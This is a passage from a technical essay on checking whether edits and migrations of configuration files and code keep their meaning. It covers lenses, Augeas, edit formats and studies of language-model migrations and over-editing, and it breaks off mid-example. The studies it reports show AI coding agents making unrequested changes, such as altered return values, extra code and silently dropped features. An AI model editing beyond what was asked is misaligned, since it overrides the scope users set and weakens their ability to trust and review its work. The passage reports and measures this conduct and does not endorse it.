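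An agent can find part of the list by querying dpkg for the configuration files that belong to a package and searching the project for scripts that mention service.yaml. It usually can't find a checksum in another company's records, an unmerged branch on a colleague's laptop or a script on a different machine. GitHub's engineers didn't anticipate how many people were checking the hashes of its archives, and an agent that has just opened a folder typically knows much less about who uses its files. If the agent doesn't write to a file, every observer passes the test, including those it has never heard of. Otherwise it needs the list, and the file's owner may be the only person who can supply it.

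## Schema migration and two-way mappings between formats

Comparing fᵢ(A) with fᵢ(B) assumes that each observer continues to read the file in the same way. A schema migration breaks that assumption on purpose. If an agent renames country to market in service.yaml, somebody has to change the service too. The useful comparison is then between the old service reading the old file and the new service reading the new one:

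f_old(A) = f_new(B).

A schema migration differs from an ordinary benevolent side effect because the old and new files belong to different state spaces (sets of all possible concrete states), each with its own abstraction function. When a lookup turns [1,2,3] into [3,1,2], the same abstraction function applies to both lists. A migrated file, by contrast, isn't a legal state under the old rules, so "the same value" has no meaning until somebody defines a relation between the two state spaces. Barnett and colleagues mention this difference when they explain why their simulation relation has to be transitive. They write that transitivity makes no sense for a relation that connects two representations, because the two sides belong to different state spaces.

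### Data refinement

Data refinement replaces one representation with another, along with all the operations that use it. To show that the replacement is correct, a programmer defines which old states correspond to which new ones and proves that the program starts in corresponding states. The programmer also proves that the old and new versions of each operation, when run in corresponding states with the same inputs, give the same result and end in corresponding states. A program that uses only these operations then behaves the same way with either representation. In Hoare's method, the abstraction function defines the correspondence.

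Suppose a service has the setting timeout: 30, which is the number of seconds it waits for a reply. A new release measures the time in milliseconds, so an agent changes the line to timeout_ms: 30000. The relation pairs timeout: n with timeout_ms: 1000n. The service also has an operation that adds five seconds when the network is slow:

| Operation | Old file afterwards | New file afterwards | Do the files correspond? |
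|---|---|---|---|
| Read the waiting time | timeout: 30 | timeout_ms: 30000 | yes |
| Add five seconds, with new code that adds 5000 | timeout: 35 | timeout_ms: 35000 | yes |
| Add five seconds, with old code that still adds 5 | timeout: 35 | timeout_ms: 30005 | no |

The agent converted the file correctly in all three rows. The last row fails because somebody missed a line in the program.

A program that nobody updated can fail without warning. Suppose one machine still runs the old release, which ignores keys it doesn't recognize and waits 10 seconds if it finds no timeout. It doesn't recognize the new timeout key, so it waits 10 seconds instead of 30 and gives up on a 20-second reply that used to arrive in time. Anyone who checks the migration by comparing quantities will find that 30 seconds equals 30,000 milliseconds and conclude that nothing has changed. If the old release rejected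 unknown keys, it would refuse to start, which is inconvenient but much easier to diagnose.

Converting the number without renaming the key would be worse, because an old reader would read `timeout: 30000` as 8 hours and 20 minutes. During an upgrade, an administrator can keep both `timeout: 30` and `timeout_ms: 30000` in the file, so that every reader waits 30 seconds. But if a colleague later changes only one line to 45 seconds, the old and new releases will wait for different lengths of time.

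Databases often have many more readers than a settings file. Suppose a database stores one city for each person, and its owner wants to allow several. *Beyond Relations* (2025) explains that the city then has to move to a separate table, and every query that reads it needs an extra join, which combines rows from two tables. Tools for migrating data don't always update these queries. *A Model-Driven Approach to Database Migration with a Unified Data Model* (2026) tests a method for moving schemas and data from tables to documents, but leaves migrating queries and data-access code to future work.

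### When the new schema has no place for something

Suppose the old service had two settings in seconds, `connect_timeout: 5` for reaching a server and `read_timeout: 30` for waiting for its answer. The new schema has only `timeout_ms`, which covers both steps, so the agent adds the two values, converts the sum to milliseconds, and writes 35000. An old file with the values 10 and 25 would also give 35000, so no program can reliably undo the migration from the new file alone.

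The behaviour also changes. The old service timed out on an unreachable server after 5 seconds, while the new one may wait 35. No conversion can avoid this, because the new schema cannot express the old limit.

Information can also be lost when converting back to the old schema. The new release accepts `timeout_ms: 1500`, but an old schema that allows only whole seconds can't represent that value. A migration that was reversible on the first day may stop being reversible once people start using the new schema.

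Keeping a copy of the old file solves the first problem, because a program can then take the missing details from the copy. Lenses formalize this idea.

### Lenses

A lens is a pair of functions that convert between a file and a view of it. The function get takes the file, s, and produces the view, v. The function put takes an edited view and the old file and produces a new file. Foster, Pilkiewicz and Pierce (2009), in *Quotient Lenses*, give the example of a database of composers in XML, a text format with nested labels. The entry for Jean Sibelius contains his name, his years of birth and death, and his nationality. The view is a single line:

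Jean Sibelius, 1865-1956

Sibelius actually died in 1957. If someone corrects the year in the view, `put` writes 1957 into the XML and copies the nationality from the old entry. If someone adds a new composer to the view, there is no old entry to copy from, so a third function, `create`, fills in a default nationality.

A lens has to satisfy two main laws:

GetPut: put(get(s), s) = s

PutGet: get(put(v, s)) = v

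GetPut means that saving an unedited view leaves the file unchanged. PutGet means that every edit to the view reaches the file, so reading the file again gives the edited view.

For the timeout, let s be the line

```yaml
timeout: 30  # agreed with the bank
```

and let the view be the time in milliseconds. Then get(s) = 30000, and put(45000, s) should give timeout: 45 with the same comment. A put that ignores the old file and writes only timeout: 30 satisfies PutGet but violates GetPut, because the comment is gone. A put that always returns the old file satisfies GetPut but violates PutGet, because the edit is gone. If the file allows only whole seconds, no put can handle a view of 1500. It would have to write some whole number of seconds, and get would then return a multiple of 1,000. The programmer has to exclude such views or allow decimals in the file.

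The GetPut equation requires the whole text to stay the same if the view hasn't changed, so put may not add a blank line, align a value or replace a quotation mark. An agent that opens a file, changes no settings and saves it with tidier spacing violates GetPut.

But the two laws are much less strict once the view has changed. For example, a put could return the old file when v = get(s) and otherwise write a new file from v alone. It would return the line with its comment if the view is still 30000, but write `timeout: 45` and drop the comment if the view is 45000. Both laws hold, because GetPut applies only to an unedited view and get doesn't return comments.

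One could add a law under which changing a setting and then changing it back restores the original file:

put(get(s), put(v, s)) = s.

This rules out the faulty put, but it is too strong for deletions. If one edit removes an entry and its comment, and a later edit adds the entry back, put has only the shortened file to work from and can't restore the comment.

A lens can also make a migration unnecessary. The new release could read `timeout: 30` through `get` and save changes through `put`. It would use milliseconds internally, while the file kept its old structure and the old readers continued to work.

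### Laws that hold up to a declared equivalence

Exact laws can be a burden when some details don't matter. Suppose the composer format allows an optional line break before the dates. The same entry then has two views, one on a single line and one on two. Under PutGet, saving either view and reading it back must return exactly that view, so put has to produce different XML for each. The XML has to store the line break somewhere, perhaps in the composer's name. Foster and colleagues point out that other programs that read the XML may not accept a line break there, and that all this work preserves information nobody wants.

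Some designers responded by weakening the laws. One weaker law requires only that, after the first save, reading and saving again changes nothing. But a put that replaces every file with the same fixed file satisfies this law, because the second save writes the same file as the first.

Foster and colleagues instead let the programmer declare which differences don't matter. In a quotient lens, the programmer chooses one equivalence relation for files and another for views, both written ∼ here, and the laws become

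put(get(s), s) ∼ s

get(put(v, s)) ∼ v.

A tool may now reformat a file whose settings haven't changed, provided the result is equivalent to the original. Suppose the equivalence declared for service.yaml is the second of the five levels of sameness, the same text apart from layout. The tool may then add a blank line but must keep the licence warning. If the equivalence requires only the same typed values, the tool may also delete the warning.

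Further laws require `get`, `put` and `create` to give equivalent results for equivalent inputs. These laws catch some careless declarations of equivalence. Suppose a programmer declares that quotation marks never matter, which makes a file containing `version: "1.10"` equivalent to one containing `version: 1.10`. `get` returns text for the first and the number 1.1 for the second. Unless the programmer also treats those two values as equivalent, `get` breaks its law, which exposes the mistake. The laws can't catch a declaration that comments never matter, because `get` doesn't return comments, so a person has to decide whether a warning in a comment is important.

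Programmers can write a canonizer instead of defining these relations by hand. A canonizer is a pair of functions called canonize and choose. Canonize converts every acceptable version of a text to a standard version, for example by removing extra spaces. Choose converts the standard version back to an acceptable one and may add layout. Two files are equivalent if canonize gives equivalent results for both. When the standard versions have to match exactly, this condition is f(A) = f(B), where f is canonize.

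Foster and colleagues added canonizers to Boomerang, a programming language for lenses on text. Each lens has a type that specifies the equivalences it respects. A precise type checker seemed impractical to implement, so they used a simpler one that records only whether an equivalence is exact equality or something looser. This was enough for all their examples, including a converter for a large genome database.

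### What Augeas keeps

Augeas is a Linux configuration editor built on lenses. It presents configuration files as a tree of names and values (Lutterkort, 2008, *AUGEAS*). When a user or program changes a value in the tree, Augeas writes the change to the original file.

Someone has to describe each file format once, by combining small lenses. A lens called store copies text, such as a computer's address, into the tree. Another, called del, leaves text such as spaces out of the tree. When Augeas saves the file, del restores the omitted text for existing entries and writes a default for new ones. In /etc/hosts, which matches network addresses with names, existing entries keep their original spacing, and a new entry gets a tab after the address.

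Lutterkort aims for a "minimal" edit, which goes beyond what the two lens laws require. Changing an alias for one computer should affect only that computer's line. Augeas doesn't write to files whose trees haven't changed, so it doesn't trigger programs that react to a write. Lutterkort (2008) says in *augeas*, a mailing list message, that keeping comments and formatting "caused most of the pain in implementing" the tool. Augeas also stores nothing of its own in the files. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes this as part of a main design goal, to let people continue editing the same files by other means.

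Like any tool that keeps comments, Augeas needs a rule for where to put them. In an example from Lutterkort, /etc/hosts lists four computers in the order localhost, router, server, ns, with a comment on its own line between router and server. Suppose a user deletes router. If Augeas restores the comment by position, it stays after the second entry, which is now server, so it appears directly above ns. If Augeas restores it by key, it stays directly above server. Both results keep the comment's full text, but if it warned people not to restart server, restoring it by position would attach the warning to ns. The lens laws allow either result because the view has changed. Whoever writes the format description chooses the rule, and the description for /etc/hosts restores comments by key.

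Augeas also rejects any description that could divide the same text between two lenses in more than one way, because the resulting tree might then depend on details of the program. If a description doesn't match a whole file, Augeas reports an error and doesn't produce a tree. In 2008, this excluded formats that allow unlimited nesting, such as the main configuration file of the Apache web server.

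An agent that replaces only the characters of one value can preserve the surrounding text in the same way, but without these checks.

### How well language models migrate configurations and databases

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test how well language models perform migrations. Two concern Travis CI and GitHub Actions, services that build and test a project whenever its developers change the code. Both services use YAML files, but with different keys and defaults.

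In *Exploring and Unleashing the Power of Large Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined 811 migrations from Travis CI to GitHub Actions by human developers and found that 47.7% took more than one commit. They also had four models translate 229 configurations each and found 1,121 errors. Only 5% were in YAML syntax. The models left out a task from the original file 192 times, kept a key that GitHub Actions doesn't support 66 times, and failed 47 times to state something that Travis CI does by default. For instance, Travis CI fetches the project's code automatically, while a GitHub Actions file needs a step to do so.

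In 35 cases, the error involved a version number ending in zero. A Travis CI file can correctly specify Python 3.10 without quotation marks, but GitHub Actions reads the same text as Python 3.1, so copying it exactly is a mistake.

The best model, GPT-4o, produced a file that ran successfully in 25.8% of cases. This rose to 75.5% when Wu and colleagues gave it a list of known pitfalls and let it use error messages to correct its work. They had compiled the list from errors on the same 229 configurations, so the success rate may be lower on other files, but GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may do better. Data refinement would also require stronger evidence than a successful run. If a model leaves out the step that runs the tests, the file may run successfully because there are no tests to fail.

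Hossain and Ghaleb (2025), in *CIgrate*, studied migration in both directions between two services. In early trials, their models silently left out features that had no direct equivalent in the other service, so the researchers told the models to mark each one with a comment beginning "TODO" for a person to handle. When they tried a specially trained model on 30 real projects, nine of the new files worked the first time, and 23 worked within two attempts.

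Whether migrating to Travis CI or to GitHub Actions is harder depends on the measure. Travis CI files averaged 0.76 out of 1 for similarity to expert-written reference versions, compared with 0.90 for GitHub Actions files. Hossain and Ghaleb attribute the lower score to having to compress explicit instructions into a format that relies on defaults. But in the 30 projects, six of 15 migrations to Travis CI worked immediately, compared with three of 15 to GitHub Actions. These samples are small, and textual similarity is a poor measure of whether two files do the same thing.

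*A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework for Task Decomposition and Dynamic Agent Generation* (2026) reports an experiment in migrating 1,006 files from Oracle's database to PostgreSQL, in which 62% passed the regeneration step and 61% the execution step after it. According to the paper, these figures describe one implementation and one set of files, not the general accuracy of such migrations. In *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026), which also covers Oracle and PostgreSQL, a program that copied the nearest answer from the training examples outperformed every system based on a language model. Migration tasks are often repetitive, so a good score may be weak evidence of how well a model handles unfamiliar cases.

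In *AptMQL-Bench*, Nguyen, Rezvani and Vujanic (2026) used coding agents and a human reviewer to move 21 databases from SQLite, which stores tables, to MongoDB, which stores nested documents. They compared the result with two mechanical methods. The first nested each row inside the row it referred to. It failed completely on six databases and silently dropped up to 25.9% of rows from several others. The lost rows referred to a parent row that didn't exist, so the new structure had no place for them. The second copied each table separately and lost nothing, but queries on the larger databases ran up to 77 times slower than with the agents' design.

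The agents' final migrations lost no data, but only after repeated checks. When a collection had many fields, the agents often left out a few. Nguyen and colleagues first compared each new collection with the agent's design for it. This couldn't reveal a column missing from the design, so they added a check that looked in the new database for the values of every original column. For 11 of the databases, the reviewer estimated spending roughly 27 minutes each on the design and the checks. The agents also translated 3,186 queries. They revised each translation until it returned exactly the same result as the original, or they flagged it for the reviewer.

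## How agents write to files and how much else they change

A migration needs a new file, but changing replicas from 5 to 4 in service.yaml only means replacing one character. An agent may still make that change by rewriting the whole file. It then has to reproduce more of the protected text, so it can damage more of it by accident.

### Four ways to change one setting

In a whole-file rewrite, the model writes all four lines of service.yaml again, and a program saves the result over the old file. The comment, version and country survive only if the model copies them correctly. That is easy with four lines and harder with a long file. Suppose a model copies each token (a word or piece of a word) correctly with probability 0.99999, independently of the others. In a file of 9,300 tokens, the chance that the whole copy is right is

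0.99999⁹³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91,

so about one copy in eleven contains an error.

A model can instead write a diff, which lists the lines to remove and add, usually with some unchanged lines around them:

```diff
@@ -3,2 +3,2 @@
 country: "NO"
-replicas: 5
+replicas: 4
```

The first line means the change covers two lines, starting at line 3, in both the old and new files. A patch tool finds those lines and makes the change. The model doesn't have to copy the rest of the file, but it has to count lines, and the tool needs a rule for handling a wrong count.

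With string replacement, the model supplies an old string and a new one, without line numbers. The old string has to be long enough to identify the right place. Replacing the first 5 in service.yaml with a 4 would change the licence limit in the comment. The string `replicas: 5` occurs only once, so it is safe to replace. If the file also had a line `min_replicas: 5`, the string would match twice, and a well-designed tool would reject the edit.

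The model can also name a field and a new value, such as replicas and 4, and leave the writing to ordinary code. If that code loads the file with PyYAML and saves it again, the comment disappears. A span editor avoids this because it uses the parser only to find where the value starts and ends. Counting from zero, the 5 on the last line of service.yaml is character 71, so the editor computes

new file = old[0:71] + "4" + old[72:],

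where old[0:71] is everything before the 5 and old[72:] is everything after it. The editor copies all other characters exactly, including those that a parser would ignore.

### Results for 83 edits to Kubernetes files

Davineni, who built a span editor of this kind, compared it with whole-file rewrites and diffs in a 2026 preprint. The test files were manifests for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines and takes its settings from YAML. Each of the 83 tasks changed one existing value, such as a memory limit or the number of replicas. Two models attempted each task five times with different random seeds, giving 415 runs per method for each model. The prompts required the models to change only the named field and to keep all comments, formatting, quotation marks and key order.

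| Method | Correct with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the smaller model | Correct with Claude Sonnet 5, the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-file rewrite | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| Diff, applied strictly | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Diff, with up to two more attempts after an error | 9.2% | 10.8% |
| Span edit | 100% | 100% |

Sonnet's whole-file rewrites failed in 10 of 415 runs. The failures occurred in six tasks, each of which succeeded with other seeds. In five of the six, the field the model was supposed to change was sometimes missing from the result. Four of the ten failures came from the two tasks that changed the number of replicas, as in the service.yaml example, but two tasks are far too few to show that this kind of edit is harder.

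A test on one day therefore doesn't guarantee the same result the next day. Rewriting also required the model to reproduce the entire manifest even for a small change, which took about 9,300 output tokens per edit, compared with 50 to 150 for naming a field and a value.

Diffs did very poorly under the strict rules, but Davineni found that most of the rejected diffs had the right content and the wrong line numbers. In a separate run, Davineni collected 415 diffs from Sonnet and applied each under increasingly tolerant rules. The percentages below are shares of all 415.

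| Rule for applying the diff | Applied | Correct | Applied but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Ignore line numbers, but require a single exact match | 67.5% | 67.5% | 0% |
| GNU patch, a standard tool, with its tolerance set to 3 | 96.4% | 82.4% | 14.0% |
| The same, also ignoring differences in spacing | 96.4% | 76.1% | 20.2% |

The wrong edits came without an error message. To see how this happens, suppose a file sets the number of copies for two services:

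```yaml
web:
  replicas: 5
worker:
  replicas: 5
```

Suppose a model writes a diff to change `replicas: 5` to `replicas: 4` for the `worker` service, but includes no surrounding lines and gets the line number wrong. A tolerant tool looks for the nearest matching line and may change the `web` service instead. In one of Davineni's cases, whether the same change to a processor request was correct depended on which of two services with identical surrounding lines the user had meant.

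The result is valid YAML, with one changed line and every comment intact. Judged by the size of the change, it would look like a perfect edit, so a small diff is weak evidence that the agent left the right things unchanged. A rule requiring a single match would have rejected this diff. Rejecting an edit is better than making the tool guess, and the agent can then try again with more context.

The span editor got a perfect score, but the benchmark gave it the correct resource, field and value, so no model took part in the edit. The result was the same on every seed because the same code ran on the same input. The other methods also received the correct change, but in words, and they still had to locate it. In practice, a model would have to supply the field and value to the span editor, and it could name the wrong field. The score shows that the editor carries out a correct instruction faithfully,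 but it doesn't measure how often an agent with a span editor would make the right change.

The editor can also change only single values that already exist. It can't add a new block of settings, and it mishandles aliases. About 80 of the 83 tasks come from a single long file, so the percentages reflect edits to one manifest more than edits to Kubernetes files in general. Davineni therefore calls the result about inconsistent seeds only indicative and plans to repeat the test with files from at least 50 projects.

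### Did the smaller model change settings or only layout?

Gemini's 97.6% failure rate could mean that the model only reformatted the manifest or that it changed other settings. If it only reformatted the manifest, the programs that load it would behave as before, although the new format might cause a checksum check to fail or break a line-based script. If it changed other settings, it violated the instruction under any interpretation of "leave the rest alone".

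Under the paper's definition, the smaller model changed or lost settings. The "collateral" category covers changes to fields other than the target. The scoring program parsed the old and new files and compared their fields, including the types of their values, so a reformatted file with the right settings should have counted as correct. Davineni tested the program on such a case. The paper's wording is less clear, because it describes the model as reflowing the file and reports that 97.6% of outputs "alter an unrelated line", which sounds like a change in layout.

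The paper gives no example of such an output, so the cause is uncertain. Gemini's answers may have stopped partway through the file. Davineni reports that this happened to Sonnet in an early run, when a 4,000-token limit cut off its rewrites and reduced its score to 2.4%. After Davineni raised the limit to 16,000, Sonnet scored 97.6%. Gemini's score under the higher limit is also 2.4%. A file missing its second half would show many changed fields, a very large diff and no invented fields, as Gemini's results do.

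However, the higher limit should have been enough for the file, and the paper attributes the failures to reflowing. Whatever the mechanism, the results suggest that the long file itself was the problem. Gemini got two tasks right on all five seeds and the other 81 wrong on all five, and all but about three of the 83 tasks came from that file. Its score is therefore poor evidence about how often small models reformat files unasked.

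Davineni also recorded whether the text of any line other than the target had changed. In 402 of Sonnet's rewrites (96.9%), no other line had changed, while 405 had the correct settings. So between 3 and 13 runs kept all the settings correct but changed the text of some other line. When explicitly told to preserve everything, the stronger model made harmless changes of form about as rarely as harmful ones.

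### Bug repairs with a known smallest fix

Davineni's tasks have one right answer, since the request names the value. A bug can be fixed in many different ways, so it is harder to decide how much of an agent's edit was necessary. To solve this, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, created the bugs themselves by introducing one or two small errors into each of 400 short Python functions with known correct solutions. For example, they replaced `<` with `<=` or shifted an index by one. Reversing the errors gives a fix of known size. Half of these fixes change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

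The researchers call a repair over-edited if it works but changes more code than the smallest fix requires. To measure this, let C be the function with the bug, G the known fix and M the model's answer. The distance d(X, Y) is the number of tokens that one must insert, delete or replace to turn X into Y, divided by the number of tokens in the longer of the two. The excess distance is

E(M) = d(M, C) − d(G, C).

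Suppose C has 100 tokens and the known fix replaces one of them, so d(G, C) = 0.01. A model that makes only this replacement has an excess of zero. If another model makes the same replacement and adds 60 tokens of checks, its answer has 160 tokens, 61 of which differ from the original. Then d(M, C) = 61/160 ≈ 0.38, and the excess is about 0.37.

Models often changed far more than the fix required, even when they repaired most of the bugs. In one task, changing a single line was enough to pass all five tests, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which checked the input, converted data types and handled missing values. The researchers gave the same function to 20 models. Among those whose answers always passed, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60. Neither more reasoning before answering nor a larger model reliably reduced the excess.

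A high excess doesn't prove that a change was unnecessary, since the repair may be another good way to fix the bug. One annotator checked 100 working repairs with high excess and found that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternatives and 4 were unclear. In a comparison of 100 pairs of repairs, when a majority of three experienced developers preferred one repair as more faithful to the original, that repair had the lower excess 97% of the time.

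Most of the extra edits went beyond style. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 530 working repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, and a repair could fall into several categories. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, 63% solved the task again by a different route, and 35% changed the function's return value or side effects. For example, one function was supposed to write measurements to a file as it took them, one record per line. GPT-5.5 fixed the bug but made the function collect all the measurements and write them as a single JSON array. The tests passed, but a program that reads the file line by line would no longer work.

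### Asking a model to keep the original code

The researchers ran every task with two requests. The first ended with "Fix and complete my function." The second added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The requests were otherwise identical, so the comparison isolates the effect of that clause.

| Model | Excess distance without the clause | With the clause | Working repairs without it | With it |
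|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, no extended reasoning | 0.070 | 0.056 | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 0.299 | 0.159 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.438 | 0.228 | 71.3% | 78.5% |
| Average of 50 model settings | 0.195 | 0.131 | 81.5% | 83.7% |

The average excess fell by a third. Pass@1, the share of working repairs when each model gets one attempt, rose by 2.3 points, with gains in 40 of the 50 settings. Preservation therefore didn't reduce correctness, at least for small bugs. The models that had changed the most code without the clause usually improved the most.

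Stronger wording can have a larger effect. With Qwen3-14B, an open model, the original clause reduced the excess from 0.123 to 0.074. A request for the smallest possible patch reduced it to 0.035, and a limit of three edited lines reduced it to 0.024. The share of working repairs was slightly higher with each of these requests than with none.

The experiment provides limited evidence about how models respond to an instruction to leave something alone. The basic request asks the model to "complete" the function as well as fix it, which may encourage additions and account for some of the excess. The average excess of 0.131 with the clause also shows that models often treat preservation as a preference, but the clause's "as much as possible" leaves room for judgement that "leave the rest alone" would not. Davineni's prompts were much more explicit, and the edits still sometimes went wrong.

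A prompt may also have less effect on larger tasks. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) cites work by Luo and colleagues in which instructions to make minimal changes barely helped agents working on whole projects.

Training is an alternative to prompting. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by letting it attempt repairs and rewarding each attempt according to

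reward = 0.1 − E(M) if the repair works, and −0.2 if it fails.

Under this rule, a working repair with an excess of 0.35 scores −0.25, which is worse than a failure. The trained model repaired 78% of functions with kinds of bugs absent from its training data, with an average excess of only 0.050. A model trained simply to imitate the smallest fixes repaired 93% of functions with familiar kinds of bugs but only 46% of those with unfamiliar ones.

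### Agents that work on whole projects

An agent in real use opens several files, runs tests and revises its work. Goel and colleagues studied 7,660 successful attempts by GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line agent, using 18 models. Of these attempts, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified, a set of reported problems in real Python projects, and 932 were on DeepSWE, which has longer tasks in five languages. The agents mostly edited by replacing strings, creating files and applying patches, but sometimes they wrote to files with shell commands.

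On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 1.09 times as many lines outside test files as the developers who originally solved the same problems. The ratio is 2.33 when the agents' changes to test files are counted and the developers' are not.

To find out which changes a task needed, the researchers divided each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. They undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If a test failed, they counted the block as needed. Suppose an agent has to make a function return nothing for an empty date instead of raising an error. It adds the fix, a type check on the input and a logging line, and it renames a variable. Only undoing the fix makes a test fail, so one block in four is needed.

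This method can't grade the agents' changes to test files, because the benchmark replaces those files before it runs its own tests. The researchers therefore count all such changes as extra edits, together with every other block that the task didn't need. On SWE-bench Verified, the extra edits consisted of

- 61% changes to tests,
- 21% code,
- 13% documentation,
- 5% comments or formatting.

Many users would welcome the new tests. When the researchers planted artificial bugs in the agents' code, the added tests detected 68% of them, compared with 46% for the projects' existing tests in the same files. On DeepSWE, where the tasks call for new features, code made up 58% of the extra edits and tests 26%.

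The 5% figure comes closest of any in these studies to measuring how often agents reformat without being asked, but it leaves out two important cases. Goel and colleagues class every change to a YAML or JSON file as configuration before they check whether it affects only the layout, so a reformatted service.yaml would not be in the 5%. The published categories add up to 100%, which suggests that extra edits to configuration files were rare in these tasks. They also count a block that contains both a fix and reformatting as needed code, so their method doesn't detect the reformatting.

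### Unneeded code and the comparison with developers

In the average agent patch on SWE-bench Verified, 11% of the code blocks were unneeded. That average includes many patches with only one code block, which the method always counts as needed because undoing it would leave no fix. Among patches with several code blocks, about a quarter of the blocks were unneeded.

Code that isn't needed to pass a test may still affect how a program behaves. The researchers had a language model write short scripts that called the changed code, and ran them with and without each unneeded block. Of the 3,559 blocks they could check this way, 3,151 (89%) changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising an error for some input that the tests didn't cover. The scripts revealed no difference for the other 408, which were mostly duplicate checks and guards with no effect. Only those 408 could qualify as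 benevolent side effects of the repair, and some of them may have effects that the scripts didn't reveal.

Developers also write code that the tests don't need, so the researchers graded the developers' patches in the same way. Which group did better depends on what counts as needed:

| A code block counts as needed if | Developers | Agents | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| undoing it makes a task test fail | 86.4% | 88.7% | +2.3 |
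| the same, or its effect on behaviour matches the developers' patch | 97.0% | 92.5% | −4.5 |
| the same as in the first row, or it has any detected effect on behaviour | 97.0% | 97.8% | +0.8 |

Under the first rule, agents leave slightly less unneeded code than developers. However, the tests are incomplete, and 33% of all the developers' code blocks were classed as unneeded. The second rule, the researchers' strengthened test, corrects for these gaps by counting a block as needed if the developers' own solution behaves the same way. Of the blocks the researchers checked, this reclassified 363 of the developers' 432 as needed, but only 1,263 of the agents' 3,559. Under the second rule, agents therefore leave more unneeded code than developers.

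Much of the reversal follows from the rule. A developer's block is part of the developers' patch, so any effect the scripts detect automatically matches that patch. An agent's block can fail to match because nobody asked for the behaviour or because the agent solved the problem in a different, equally good way. The third rule removes this disadvantage, but it also accepts every unrequested change that has an effect.

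For a user who wants everything else left alone, the second rule is closer to the right standard, since it doesn't excuse a change merely because it has an effect. But it still uses one developer's solution to define what the task required. The evidence doesn't show whether agents generally over-edit more or less than people do, but it does show large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task, compared with 0.34 for Sonnet.

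### Removing the extra code afterwards

Goel and colleagues also traced each unneeded code block to the step at which the agent wrote it. The agents wrote 83% of the blocks as part of what they presented as the fix. Only 4% came from debugging, such as temporary messages the agent forgot to delete, so a tool that only cleans up debugging code would remove very few of the blocks.

The researchers then tried two ways of cleaning up a finished patch without the benchmark's tests. In the first, a model tried to justify each change and dropped those it couldn't. In the second, a program undid each block and left it out if the project's existing tests and the agent's own tests still passed. They scored both methods under the strengthened rule.

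| Method | Share of dropped blocks that were unneeded | Share of unneeded blocks it found | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by a model | 66% | 36% | 98% |
| Removal guided by tests | 46% | 67% | 89% |

The two rows cover different sets of patches because only 2,495 had suitable tests for the second method. They still show a clear trade-off, because model review misses most of the unneeded code, while more than half of the code a program could remove without failing the tests was needed. Neither method can replace a record of what the user allowed the agent to change.

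### What each measure treats as unchanged

The three studies define an unwanted change differently. Each measure discards some information before it compares the old and new versions, as the functions for the five levels of sameness do. Davineni's main score compares typed values. Zhu and colleagues remove comments and formatting differences before they count tokens, so their measure is closest to the level of parsed content. Goel and colleagues separate comments and formatting from code, then check whether the tests depend on each block of code.

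| Measure | Adds a blank line | Deletes a comment | Renames a variable or setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davineni's score for correctness | ignores it | ignores it | counts a renamed setting |
| Davineni's score for format | counts it | counts it | counts it |
| Excess distance, from Zhu and colleagues | ignores it | ignores it | counts a renamed variable |
| Unneeded code, from Goel and colleagues | leaves it out as formatting | leaves it out as a comment | counts a variable renamed in a separate block, if the tests still pass |

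A model can therefore have an excess distance of zero even if it corrects one token, deletes every comment and changes the width of every line. But renaming a local variable increases the distance, even if the function behaves exactly as before. In one of the researchers' examples, o4-mini renamed nearby variables while fixing a bug, and the new names added to its distance.

These choices suit the studies' purposes. Zhu and colleagues wanted to know how much logic a reviewer must recheck, and counting line breaks would have obscured that. But a user who protects service.yaml may care most about the comment with the licence limit. Davineni's scoring program would give full marks for correctness to an agent that sets replicas to 4 and deletes that comment. If the agent did the equivalent in a Python function, its excess distance would be zero and it would leave no unneeded code. Of the four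 measures in the table, only Davineni's format score would penalise the lost comment, and it covers 83 edits, nearly all to the same file.

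## How to check that a rewrite kept the meaning

If an agent rewrites part of service.yaml, someone may want to confirm that the settings are still the same. The table lists six ways to do this, starting with the easiest.

| Check | What goes in | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Byte hash | both files | the bytes are the same |
| Parsed content | both files and a parser | that parser returns equal settings |
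| Canonical form | both files and rules for writing equal data in one standard way | the standard versions are identical |
| Syntax tree | two versions of a program and a parser for its language | the statements and their nesting are the same |
| Tests | two versions of a program and some inputs | both behave the same way on those inputs |
| Formal equivalence checking | two versions of a program and a mathematical model of the language | in that model, both give the same results for every input |

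The byte hash is also the strictest check, since one extra blank line makes it fail. The later checks can accept rewrites that look very different from the original, but they take more work and depend on more assumptions.

### Bytes and parsed settings

An exact comparison works even for a file that has to change in one place. Let a be everything in service.yaml before the value of replicas, and b everything after it. The old file is a + "5" + b, so the new one should be exactly a + "4" + b. If it is, the comment, the quotation marks and the spacing are unchanged. If it isn't, the comparison can't show whether the difference matters.

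A checker can accept harmless differences by parsing both files and comparing the results, as Davineni's scoring program does. It must also confirm that the requested change was made, because an unedited file always matches the original. In *SWE Refactor Bench*, Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) had coding agents move 20 software projects to a different language, framework, platform or build tool. In 30 of 520 attempts, the project passed every test of its behaviour but failed a separate audit of whether the agent had carried out the move.

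Comparing parsed content misses lost comments, and it can also miss a change of type. In Python, `1 == True` and `5 == 5.0` are both true. A checker that loads two files as dictionaries and compares them with `==` will find no difference between `debug: true` and `debug: 1`, although the service that reads the file may accept only one of them. The checker has to compare types as well as values.

### Canonical forms

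A canonical form is a single standard way of writing each value, so that files with the same content become identical text. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme is a published set of rules of this kind. It removes the spaces and line breaks between elements, sorts the keys of every object, and prescribes one spelling for each number and string. For example,

```json
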